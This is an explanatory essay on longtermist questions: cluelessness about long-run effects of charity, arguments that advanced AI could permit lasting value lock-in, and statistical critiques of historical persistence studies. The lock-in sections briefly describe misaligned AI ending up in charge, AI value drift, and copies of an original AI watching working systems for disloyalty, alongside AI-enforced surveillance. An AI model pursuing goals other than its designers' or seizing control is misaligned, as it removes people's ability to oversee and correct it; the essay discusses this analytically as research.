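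Mogensen argues that the real choice between the two charities has this structure. Long-run effects account for nearly all the difference in expected value, and the evidence about them is too limited and too mixed to rule out every probability function on which granting wishes has the higher expected value. If so, someone who cares only about doing the most good does not have to prefer the charity that saves lives. Mogensen acknowledges that he cannot prove that a reasonable set of probability functions must be wide enough to include such functions, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct. But he says he knows of no convincing theory that supports those rankings without understating the uncertainty.

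The argument depends on effects that last. If the consequences of a larger population faded within a century or two, w would be smaller and the extinction estimate would hardly matter. The nets might well then be the better choice in every row. So if the sceptics are right that effects fade, cluelessness is a weaker objection to ordinary charity.

Maximality has its own problem, which Mogensen illustrates with two bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 30% to 70%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value at one end of your range, so maximality allows you to refuse one and then the other. A more cautious rule, which favours the option with the best worst case, avoids this problem. But in the table, that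 rule would require you to fund the wishes.

### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

A newer argument concerns unawareness, which means that people have not thought of, or cannot grasp, some possible outcomes of the actions they are considering. The uncertainty discussed so far has been about known questions, such as whether more people would be a good thing. Thorstad's option unawareness is also different, because it concerns actions that people overlook.

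Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages trying to improve the distant future. That person might have spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably not have thought of the scientific and industrial revolutions. People today may be missing something equally important that could reverse their conclusions.

A common response is to group the effects nobody has thought of into one catch-all outcome and give it a probability and a value. Suppose a policy's known effects are worth 100, and there is a 20% chance of a major effect that nobody has thought of. The policy's expected value is −100 if that effect would be worth −1,000 on average, and 300 if it would be worth +1,000. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that any single figure for the unknown part would be arbitrary, so people should use the whole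 range.

DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, also titled *Cluelessness*, reduces the argument to three premises:

- To prefer one action on impartial grounds, you must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would assign it the higher expected value.
- If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds for expecting this of either action.
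- Because of unawareness, everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse.

It follows that nobody can justify preferring one action to another by their total consequences. Honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

The argument depends most on the third premise. DiGiovanni trusts intuitive judgments when people understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases, and finds that neither condition holds for the distant future. That future may depend on superintelligent AI and space settlement, which nobody has experienced. Effective altruists have also repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of a project. This record is a good reason for caution, but a list of reversals leaves out the judgments that survived further thought, so it is hard to say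 how unreliable such judgments are.

DiGiovanni argues against assuming that the unknown effects cancel out. Each new discovery should change our expectations about what remains undiscovered, so we can't treat the unknown good and bad effects as symmetric. People may also be more likely to notice some kinds of consequence than others, perhaps because they find them interesting. A commenter on his summary sees this as good news, because anyone who knows the direction of a bias can correct for it. That works where the evidence points one way, but DiGiovanni claims that it points both ways and that there is no principled way to weigh it.

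### Best guesses

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays, but that the judges withheld the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton. Since two of the three had published arguments for cluelessness, their verdict is only weak evidence that the critiques fail.

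Outside the contest, Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, distinguishes cluelessness from ordinary difficulty. He argues that even when a question is very hard, it may still be possible to form a reasonable view on it. He also argues that one precise probability may be the best supported even if nobody can describe a procedure for finding it. He thinks we should be more confident that starting a nuclear war is bad in expectation than that all three of DiGiovanni's premises are true.

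A commenter asked Chappell to imagine an opponent whose best guess is that nuclear war would be good, because the survivors would be more careful or because better aliens would eventually take humanity's place. The commenter asked why we should trust either person's judgment, since evolution has eliminated people with bad judgment about jumping off cliffs, but nothing has eliminated bad judgment about the whole future. Chappell answered that a sceptic can make the same demand of any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past. This is true, but predictions about an action's total consequences, unlike everyday predictions, do not fail visibly when they are wrong.

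Chappell also proposes that actions that look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run. Even a weak tendency would give people some guidance. The commenter replied with the example of farmed animals. If humanity's present effect on them is bad enough to outweigh everything else it does, the principle counts in favour of human extinction, which Chappell does not support. He must therefore be weighing the principle against other considerations, and the difficulty of weighing them produces complex cluelessness.

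Chappell also rejects the first premise, using an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Two bags each contain a holiday ticket, one for the Alps and one for a beach, and you do not know which is in which. You find the two holidays incomparable, and an extra $20 would not change that. One bag also contains $20. You should obviously take that bag, even though you know that you would have no preference once you saw the tickets. So it can be rational to prefer an option even if you would lose that preference with more information. But the bags are symmetrical apart from the money. However you compare the holidays, the bag with $20 is the better bet, and maximality also permits only that choice. Bed nets and wishes have no such symmetry, so the example does not show that they are comparable.

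### Robust options and graded comparisons

A person could look for actions that do well on many probability functions instead of settling on one. Elliott Thornley points out in his winning essay that if an option is not the best on any function in the set, under standard assumptions some random mixture of other options beats it on all of them. Suppose a family planning programme is worth 600, 100 and −300 in the three rows of the last table. Tossing a coin to choose between it and the ordinary nets has an expected value of 50, 550 and 1,100, which is better than the wishes in every row. Splitting the money equally between the two would do as well if half the budget achieved half as much.

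This shows that even someone with very imprecise probabilities can rule out some options. In practice, they would need to know how the family planning programme, including its unknown side effects, performs on every probability function, and Mogensen doubts that any real programme is understood well enough. Clifton adds that the remaining options are only weakly supported, because an action can be the best on one function and terrible on another.

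In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects to maximality's all-or-nothing verdicts. *A note against the maximality rule* gives the example of someone who assigns a probability range of 45% to 65% to the claim that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. If the possible gain and loss are equally large, maximality gives no preference. If the range started at 51% instead, maximality would require this person to favour a pause. Vinding finds such a jump implausible, since nobody can say exactly where the range's limits should be.

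Vinding's alternative is to measure how strongly the ranges favour one option. One possible score is the distance between their midpoints divided by the sum of their half-widths, so a score above 1 means the ranges do not overlap. The nets have a midpoint of 1,000 and a half-width of 1,500, so their score against the wishes is 990/1,500, or 0.66.

However, scores of this kind can reverse a preference when the same unrelated prospect is added to both options. In one of Vinding's examples, option A's expected values run from −1 to 1 and option B's from −2 to 0. The addition swaps the two ranges, although the difference between the options has not changed. Vinding suggests that this may be acceptable. A more basic difficulty is that if the ends of the ranges are very vague, the midpoints are too.

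### Keeping options open

People who do not know what would help could save money, do research and avoid irreversible steps until they know more. Vinding thinks unawareness favours this strategy, because the ability to respond to new discoveries is more valuable when there are more of them to come. DiGiovanni answers that research and saving themselves have large side effects, for instance on which future gets locked in, and that nobody can assess those effects either. The strategy also assumes that later generations will make good use of what they inherit.

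West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, is more hopeful about learning. West models unawareness as a shortage of thinking time: people know the relevant facts but have not worked out all their implications. On this model, they can estimate how much they are still missing and decide when they have thought enough. The model fits a planner who has overlooked a consequence of familiar facts better than it fits the medieval altruist, who could not have worked out the facts about industrial society in the year 1200, however long they thought.

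### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Another proposal, called bracketing, is to ignore the consequences we are clueless about and decide by the rest. *Bottom-up bracketing*, a prize-winning essay in the competition, applies this person by person. One act is preferable to another if it is better for someone and, as far as anyone can tell, not worse for anyone else. A child who would otherwise die of malaria clearly gains from a bed net. We may be unable to say whether the net helps or harms any particular stranger in the year 3000, so the child's interest decides the matter.

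The result depends on how we divide up the consequences. Mogensen points out that we could invent a name for whoever would reach a certain high level of welfare if we chose one act. The other act would then be certain to be worse for the person with that name. DiGiovanni finds bracketing promising but doubts that it can guide decisions, because donating to bed nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. Bracketing by date would avoid these problems, but a cutoff at 100 years is as arbitrary as the precise probabilities it replaces.

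### Whether short-term priorities survive

Cluelessness also applies to short-term causes. Its central example is a short-term health programme, in which donors fund bed nets to prevent malaria but the effects on population and extinction remain uncertain. Some people nevertheless take cluelessness as a reason to give up on the distant future and return to short-term causes, which bracketing usually favours.

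Greaves finds the same structure in decisions about going to war, raising taxes, choosing a job and having children. Most people make such choices without feeling paralysed, so either they should feel less troubled about charity too, or her three conditions do not fully explain the feeling of cluelessness. Halstead (2019), commenting on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, similarly notes that the arguments seem to apply to self-interest, yet he will still not walk blindly into the road. DiGiovanni can reply that a pedestrian's aim is much narrower than the good of everyone who will ever live, and that people have plenty of experience with traffic. Although this reply justifies taking care when crossing the road, it does not support the claim that a health programme or a tax reform makes the world better overall.

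The problem also affects, at least partly, moral theories other than consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes alone. Williamson (2022) uses cluelessness against both consequentialism and a view on which people should satisfy the strongest relevant moral claims on them. A donor can still choose bed nets out of compassion for the children who would otherwise die. But *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* quotes a judge who observes that, on any plausible moral view, people should save two drowning children rather than one if all else is equal. Anyone who accepts that must explain why the number of children matters but the unknown consequences of saving them do not.

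## The view that advanced AI will make lasting control possible

Some researchers agree with the sceptics that most past regimes, laws and values have faded, but expect advanced AI to make lasting ones possible. They attribute the fading to particular causes, such as invasions, rebellions, disruptive inventions and the deaths of rulers. If AI removes those causes, the lifespans of past institutions are weak evidence about how long new ones could last. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

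Early statements of this view had little detailed argument behind them. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, admitted that his main discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, conclude that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue any of a wide variety of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They assume AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but not superintelligence. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would build such an institution.

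### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues worry most about global value lock-in among the events that could greatly reduce the number of likely long-run outcomes. After global value lock-in, all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than was once possible and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Lock-in could also happen without a single ruler, for example if independent groups of settlers left Earth in many directions and made worldwide coordination permanently impossible.

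According to *What is lock-in?*, which compares several definitions, Riedel had earlier used a narrower one that required a single AI-based decision-maker at the top of the world order whose values never change. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* describes lock-in as making key aspects of the future almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because whether a change is possible depends on who would make it. For example, a ruler might be able to reform a society at any moment but never want to, which MacAskill regards as one of the central cases of lock-in.

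They acknowledge a drawback in their own definition. It treats a dictator's rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and remains open to changing its mind. Lock-in therefore need not be bad, and a permanent guarantee of basic rights would count as lock-in.

### Storing a goal without error

An institution meant to last must first record its purpose. Written documents leave gaps, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought about a new technology. An AI system could question the founders at length about unusual cases, and the institution could then store the whole system and use it as a judge. If it becomes possible to copy a human brain into software, the institution could store copies of the founders.

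Digital storage can then preserve this record almost perfectly. A computer can keep several copies of every digit, regularly compare them and restore any that disagree with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong at each check, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and 0.001% of the time with five. Because each extra copy makes errors so much rarer, the hardware needed per step of a calculation grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

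Keeping multiple copies works only if their errors are independent, and a meteor that hits a computer damages every copy inside it. The institution would therefore keep its data, AI systems and equipment at many sites and rebuild any site it lost. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy the institution. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending civilisation for good. They expect an AI-run institution to be safer than that, because it would be immune to disease and could use nuclear power while dust blocked the sun.

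### Keeping AI loyal to the goal

A perfect record of the founders' values would not preserve those values if the AI systems acting on it pursued other goals. Researchers have not solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires only an easier version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, and its values would only have to be close to the founders'. It could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if even this version proves too hard and companies keep building more capable systems, misaligned AI will end up in charge, which would also be a lasting change.

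An AI that runs a country must keep learning, and even if it starts out loyal and its hardware makes no errors, what it learns could change its values. The proposed remedy is to keep an untouched copy of the original AI and restart that copy whenever a hard case arises.

For example, a constitution might guarantee elections, and a thousand years later people might ask whether digital minds can vote. The institution could restart a hundred copies of the original judge, give them the facts in different orders and let them debate. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. If the copies agreed, working systems would follow the ruling, and copies that had learned less would watch those systems for signs of disloyalty. If the copies kept disagreeing, the institution could choose a safe compromise and avoid the topic in future.

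An institution that feared drift in its values enough could halt philosophy, or even all technological progress. If it allowed open-ended reflection instead, its values might change in the same direction as everyone else's. Finnveden and colleagues concede that if careful moral reasoning always leads to similar conclusions, people could lock in a wide variety of values only by forbidding some of that reasoning. In that case, q would be high for any good outcome that reflection would have reached anyway.

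They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, though they are less sure about loyalty than about data storage or defence. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

### Removing the old causes of change

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why governments have not lasted, and explain how each could disappear.

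| Cause of change | Past example | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China | AI that does not age, or much longer human lives |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The discovery of all major technologies |
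| Rebellion | Soldiers and police joined coups or let them happen | Loyal AI in every essential job |

Removing only one of the causes that end a ruler's control may prolong it only slightly. An analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, because the risk of overthrow would remain. For example, a ruler with an 8% yearly risk of overthrow and a 2% yearly risk of death lasts ten years on average. Ending ageing alone raises that to 12.5 years, and ending overthrow alone raises it to 50. Only ending both removes these limits on the reign. The case for lasting control therefore depends on several changes happening together.

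To show that lasting control is possible, Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal AI systems do all its essential work, so it cannot lose power to a strike or a mutiny. It could also assign an AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting computing power comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person watched. Computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade. Two more decades at those rates would reduce the yearly cost per person to between about $1 and $2,400, although Finnveden and colleagues warn that current chip designs are approaching physical limits.

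The institution might not need such close surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons capable of worldwide destruction and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. The main remaining threat would be an alien civilisation, which might be just as powerful, but the authors expect no contact for billions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long without making any progress.

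### MacAskill's three conditions

MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published in August 2025 as part of *Better Futures*, uses this argument to answer critics who say that effects wash out. MacAskill argues that an effect escapes the objection if it meets three conditions:

- Path dependence: it could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently.
- Extreme persistence: it should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, even if that is very long.
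- Predictable value: it should change how good we expect the distant future to be.

He matches these to contingency, persistence and significance. In the formula for a shrinking difference, they broadly require a low q, a low r and a nonzero expected v.

Technology that preserves any set of values equally well meets the second condition, but we can't tell from it which values will win. MacAskill's clearest case for the third condition is dictatorship, because people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. He also points out that anyone who thinks an AI takeover would make the distant future worse is already predicting that one kind of civilisation would be worse in the long run than another.

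### Technologies that extend control

MacAskill argues that AI-run institutions could lock in values without a world government. A single country could adopt an AI-enforced constitution, which could last indefinitely if that country later dominated the world or kept a secure share of power. Two rival countries could also sign a permanent treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to verify this.

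Immortality would let rulers keep power themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into software in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with duplicates. Without outside interference, nobody in such a regime would have wanted to change it.

Rulers could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences their makers choose, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens who were made to support the regime. Values could become fixed even in a free society. If moral progress happens partly because each generation grows up with somewhat different views, it may stop once people can make the next generation agree with them.

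Finally, people may learn to edit their own beliefs and desires. A believer could choose to be certain of a religion whatever the evidence, perhaps under pressure from others to prove their loyalty. Someone who chose to obey a religious teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, would have no motive to undo the choice. This matters for the long run mainly if such people also hold power for a very long time.

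### Fewer disruptions

New inventions have often overturned existing powers. MacAskill expects this to end at technological maturity, when society has discovered essentially everything it can. Even before then, better forecasting would help leaders avoid mistakes and manage natural hazards. A world government or a single dominant country would also face no foreign competition. A world dictatorship would make permanent control much more likely, but it would not settle everything at once, because the dictator might still choose to reflect or give up power.

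Power could also be stable when several groups share it, if defence is much easier than attack. Nuclear weapons are a partial example, because even a strong country hesitates to invade a nuclear power. Past periods when defence was easier were temporary, and attackers eventually found ways to defeat castles and trenches.

MacAskill thinks star systems are probably easier to defend than to conquer, although he is not confident. An invading fleet would have to travel for years in plain view. Defenders could surround their system with dust, which would cause powerful explosions when it struck ships moving at close to the speed of light. They could also threaten to destroy whatever the invaders wanted. If defence is easier, whoever first acquired a star might keep it indefinitely.

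How stars are allocated would therefore have lasting effects. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes the risk that a free-for-all could favour people who only want to acquire and consume resources. But MacAskill notes that secure borders alone would not lock in values, because ideas could still spread between star systems.

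People might face these choices soon after advanced AI is developed. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Capturing that much energy would require a vast industry in space, which he thinks AI could build quickly.

### Lock-in escape velocity

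A group does not need all these technologies at the start. In MacAskill's example, a world government is very likely to hold power for ten years. During that time it finds a way to secure another 20 years, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended life expectancy faster than they aged.

Whether such a regime lasts depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. The table takes a regime with a 5% risk of losing power in its first ten years and compares three possibilities for what follows.

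| Risk of losing power | Chance of surviving 1.3 million years | Chance of surviving 1.3 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every ten years | Effectively none | Effectively none |
| 5% in each stage, while stages double in length | 42% | 25% |
| 5% in the first stage, then half as much in each new stage | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, the yearly risk is roughly inversely proportional to the time already survived. The regime is certain to fall eventually, but its chance of surviving declines so slowly that its expected lifetime is infinite. To have any chance of lasting forever, its yearly risk must decline faster, as in the last row. The example doesn't show whether a real government could keep reducing its risk this fast.

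Finnveden and colleagues had described a similar process, and added that a group could begin it before it had committed all the resources permanent stability requires, acquired all the technology, or decided what it ultimately wanted to preserve. There might then be no obvious moment when lock-in happened. MacAskill infers that the point of no return could come well before permanent control is possible, and perhaps already has for some values. The liberal ideas in the US Constitution have survived, in modified form, for over 250 years. If the United States leads the world into the age of AGI and builds AI-enforced institutions on those ideas, the founders will have shaped the very distant future.

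Gradually extending a pause in AI development can also preserve freedom of choice. In October 2025, MacAskill suggested in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* that a one-month pause could lead to a longer one if leaders realised during that month that they needed more time.

### Whether anyone would try

Power is still fairly dispersed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, to change this, because a small lead could soon become a decisive one. He puts the chance that such an explosion begins within ten years at over one in three in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of his essay. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in November 2026 that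 recent evidence for faster AI progress also makes an explosion more likely.

Leaders would have reasons to tighten their control during such a period. Surveillance might help them prevent biological attacks, and rulers who could live indefinitely would benefit from their power for much longer. MacAskill also cites the many rulers who have tried to eliminate rival beliefs. In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared by 1350. Such cases are good evidence that future leaders would want lasting control, but weaker evidence that they could achieve it, since many regimes that carried out purges soon collapsed.

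Later work from Forethought examines how one country might gain a decisive lead. On a November 2026 podcast announced in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Davidson discussed whether the United States could lock rivals out of space. They considered why SpaceX's Starship rocket might give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and how rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, lasers and attacks on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to exclude others but not to use them.

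People might also want some permanent agreements for mutual benefit. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains that some deals are possible only while neither side knows how events will turn out. For example, two countries with equal chances of winning control of space could agree that the winner will give the loser a fifth of space's resources. Once one country had won, it would have little reason to make that deal. This gives even cautious leaders a motive to settle some questions early.

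### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning the spread of its possible values, will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of the reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

A simplified future with two equally likely outcomes, one excellent and one worthless, illustrates the estimate. The variance would fall by a third on average if events this century had a one-in-three chance of completely settling which outcome occurred. It would fall by the same amount if events were certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other. The estimate is therefore compatible with either a moderate risk of total lock-in or a high probability of partial lock-in.

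The figure is MacAskill's personal judgement. He does not derive it from data or a model, and he says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen. The figure also does not measure how much of the change anyone could deliberately steer, because a war or an accidental discovery could narrow the range of possible futures just as much as a well-made plan.

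## Whether the historical findings survive stricter statistics

The studies of forced labour, the slave trade, the plough and medieval pogroms persuaded many economists because the statistical links looked too strong to be due to chance. Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, suspects that many such links look strong only because nearby places tend to resemble each other. If so, the studies are much weaker evidence that historical differences fade slowly.

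### Why maps mislead

Researchers usually judge a link by its t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. The p-value is the probability of getting a t-statistic at least as far from zero if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%, which in a large sample of independent observations means a t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2.

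Many persistence studies report t-statistics much larger than 2. Kelly's slides, *Understanding persistence* (2020), cover 25 studies, of which 14 had a t-statistic above 3.3, including six above 5.1. A researcher who tries enough combinations of variables may reach 2 by luck, but is unlikely to reach 5.

Regional trends can produce such numbers without any historical effect. Many things in Italy change steadily from north to south, so a medieval custom that was more common in the north will correlate with income today even if it never affected income. Regional trends are also strong in the plough study, where a country's world region and distance from the equator account for 63% of the variation in ancestral plough use and 40% of the variation in women's labour force participation. If something else about these regions explains the whole link between the two, the plough made no difference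 to women's work today, and its contingency is zero.

Spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other, causes trouble even where there is no trend. In a 2025 article, which shares its title with Kelly's 2019 paper, Conley and Kelly placed 250 imaginary towns at random in a square. They gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" value, generated separately so that neither could affect the other. For each variable, neighbouring towns had values so similar that the 250 towns gave about as much information about the average as 12 independent ones would.

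They then repeated the exercise many times and calculated t-statistics as if the towns were independent.

| Size of t-statistic, in either direction | Share expected with independent towns | Share in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 5% | 38% |
| Above 3 | 0.3% | 21% |
| Above 4 | 0.006% | 8% |

A researcher would have to ignore every t-statistic below 4.4 to keep false positives to 5%. Kelly compares the patterns in such data to faces in clouds.

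### Tests with artificial history

In 2019, Kelly first checked 28 published studies by replacing their historical variables with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. For some variables with a nominal p-value of one in a million, the noise explained the modern outcome better than the real variable over a third of the time.

Conley and Kelly developed this into a placebo test and applied it to 30 studies from leading journals. For each study, they remove the regional trend from the real historical variable and estimate how quickly the similarity between places declines with distance. They then generate many artificial variables with the same spatial pattern and rerun the study's regression with each one. If the real variable has a t-statistic of 4 and a fifth of the artificial ones have one at least as large, the placebo p-value is 20%.

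The same simulations test each study's standard errors. If those are right, only about 5% of the artificial variables should appear significant at the 5% level. In the original regressions, the share was above 10% in 21 of the 24 studies where Conley and Kelly could run the test. It was 14% for the study of mistrust, 30% for the plough study and 58% for a study of Jesuit missions in South America. They did not run placebos for historical variables with only two values, such as whether a district was subject to the mita.

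Their synthetic-outcome test keeps the real historical data but replaces the modern outcome with artificial ones. These have the same regional trend and local similarity as the real outcome, but no influence from the historical variable. They then count how often the historical variable appears to explain an artificial outcome as strongly as it explains the real one. For 14 of the 30 original regressions, this happened more than 5% of the time, so a trend plus noise could plausibly have produced those results.

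### Adding a simple trend

A milder check is to add a regional trend to each regression and leave its standard errors alone. For studies of a single country or continent, Conley and Kelly added a smooth curve in latitude and longitude. For global studies they added world regions and distance from the equator. Ten of the 30 effects stopped being significant. (The paper's introduction says 11, but its table of results shows ten.)

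The mita's effect on household consumption, already fragile in Dell's own checks, was no longer statistically significant under the stricter statistics, as its p-value rose from 0.001 to 0.321. The p-value for the effect of slave exports on trust in neighbours stayed below 0.001, and the p-value for the plough result was 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

Trends also affect the size of the estimates. In the 2020 paper that accompanied the slides, Kelly applied three basic checks to 25 studies and found that effects typically shrank by more than half. If the correlations that Sevilla averaged shrank by half, they would explain about 2% of the variation in modern outcomes instead of 8%.

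### The full correction

Conley and Kelly's preferred regression corrects for both trends and autocorrelation. It has the form

modern outcome = β × historical variable + controls + surface(location) + error,

where β is the effect of interest. The surface is a flexible sheet stretched over the map, which they build from a small number of undulating curves running north–south and east–west. A statistical criterion that penalises complexity decides how many components to keep. In a study of literacy in nineteenth-century Prussia by Becker and Woessmann, 18 components capture about 80% of the differences in literacy between counties.

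The errors of neighbouring places may still be similar after this step, so Conley and Kelly divide the map into a few large blocks, usually four, and base the standard errors on differences between blocks. The blocks need to be large because places on either side of a border resemble each other. In a large block, most places are far from the border, so the block averages are close to independent. Conley and Kelly use the placebo simulations to choose the number of blocks.

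After this correction, only two of the 30 effects were significant at 5%. One links the Spanish Inquisition's activity to present-day income in Spain, and the other links trust to folk tales in which tricksters are punished. Two more were significant at 10%: the link between medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote, and the finding that people attach less importance to tradition if their ancestors lived in a variable climate. Only the Inquisition study passed the synthetic-outcome test at 5%, with a p-value of 0.047.

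| Historical variable and later outcome | Published p-value | With a simple trend | With the full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave exports and trust in neighbours | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Plough use and women's work | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| The mita and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.19 |
| Protestantism and literacy in Prussia | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
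| Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Climate variability and tradition | 0.011 | 0.280 | 0.07 |
| Folk tales and trust | 0.004 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |
| The Inquisition and income | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |

These results fail for different reasons. The Prussian estimate falls by only about 16% when Conley and Kelly add the surface, and loses significance only when they use large blocks to calculate the standard error. The link is still there, but its size is very uncertain. The mistrust result is insignificant even without the blocks, but here Conley and Kelly also add indicators for the homelands of the Fon, Yoruba and Igbo. Slave traders took very large numbers of people from these areas, so the indicators may remove part of the effect that Nunn and Wantchekon set out to measure.

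### Reading an insignificant result

If none of the 30 effects were real, chance would make about 1.5 of them significant at 5% and three at 10%. The actual numbers, two and four, are hardly higher. But 25 of the 30 corrected p-values are below 0.5, and chance would put only about half of them there. Some of the effects may therefore be real but too uncertain to detect. Or journals may have chosen these studies for their strong initial correlations, which would lower even the corrected p-values.

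Conley and Kelly write that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand." They do not claim to have refuted anyone, and they warn that one fragile regression in a paper does not make its other regressions fragile.

The stricter method has low power, meaning it often misses real effects. With four blocks, a t-statistic must exceed 3.2 instead of about 2 to be significant at 5%. A true effect three standard errors in size would pass an ordinary test about 85% of the time, but a test with four blocks only about half the time. Removing a regional trend can also remove part of a real effect. For example, if raiders took more people near the coast and this made coastal peoples less trusting, part of that effect is itself a regional trend.

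Which findings survive also depends on how uncertainty is calculated. For the 15 largest studies, Conley and Kelly estimated the effect separately in each block and compared the results. The Inquisition study no longer came close to significance. Studies of the tsetse fly in Africa and saints' day festivals in Mexico had 95% intervals that excluded zero, although both had failed the main correction. Whether a finding survives is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the effect is real.

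Estimates also vary from region to region. Conley and Kelly split the data from 27 studies into three regions each, using fewer controls, and in 18 studies the effect in at least one region ran opposite to the overall result. If the results were pure noise, with each region equally likely to go either way, that would happen in about 20 of the 27. A real effect could also differ between regions, but then a single average would be a poor guide to what the same event would do elsewhere.

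These tests mainly widen the range of plausible answers to the long-run question. An interval that includes zero may also include the published effect, so the tests aren't evidence that r + q, the rate at which a difference disappears, is high. But researchers can no longer cite a t-statistic of 5 as proof that historical effects don't fade quickly.

### Replies from persistence researchers

Hans-Joachim Voth, a co-author of both the pogrom study and the Inquisition study, answered Kelly's early work in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2020). He mainly objected that Kelly had tested only the first regression in each paper, which usually has few controls. In Kelly's test of the Prussian study, noise outperformed the first regression 56% of the time. When Voth repeated the test with the controls from later in the paper, including location and 35 district indicators, it did so only 1% of the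 time. The district indicators limit the comparison to counties within the same district, so differences between districts no longer affect the result.

Conley and Kelly accounted for this objection by testing regressions with full sets of controls. The Prussian result passes their placebo test when they calculate standard errors by the original method. The remaining dispute is over how much independent information a few hundred neighbouring counties contain.

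Voth also objected that Kelly had tested only the Nazi vote, one of the pogrom study's five measures of anti-Semitism. For attacks on synagogues, Voth found that noise outperformed the real variable just 2% of the time. Conley and Kelly's later article still tests only the vote. Their test of the mita also uses household consumption and leaves out children's stunted growth, Dell's firmer finding. Results on more outcomes do strengthen the evidence, but less than independent results would, because the same regional pattern could affect all of them.

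Voth considered Timothy Conley's 1999 correction for spatial autocorrelation sufficient. It accounts for similar errors among places within a chosen distance. Conley and Kelly's simulations show that it helps considerably but still gives too many false positives when the similarity extends over long distances, as it does in most of these studies.

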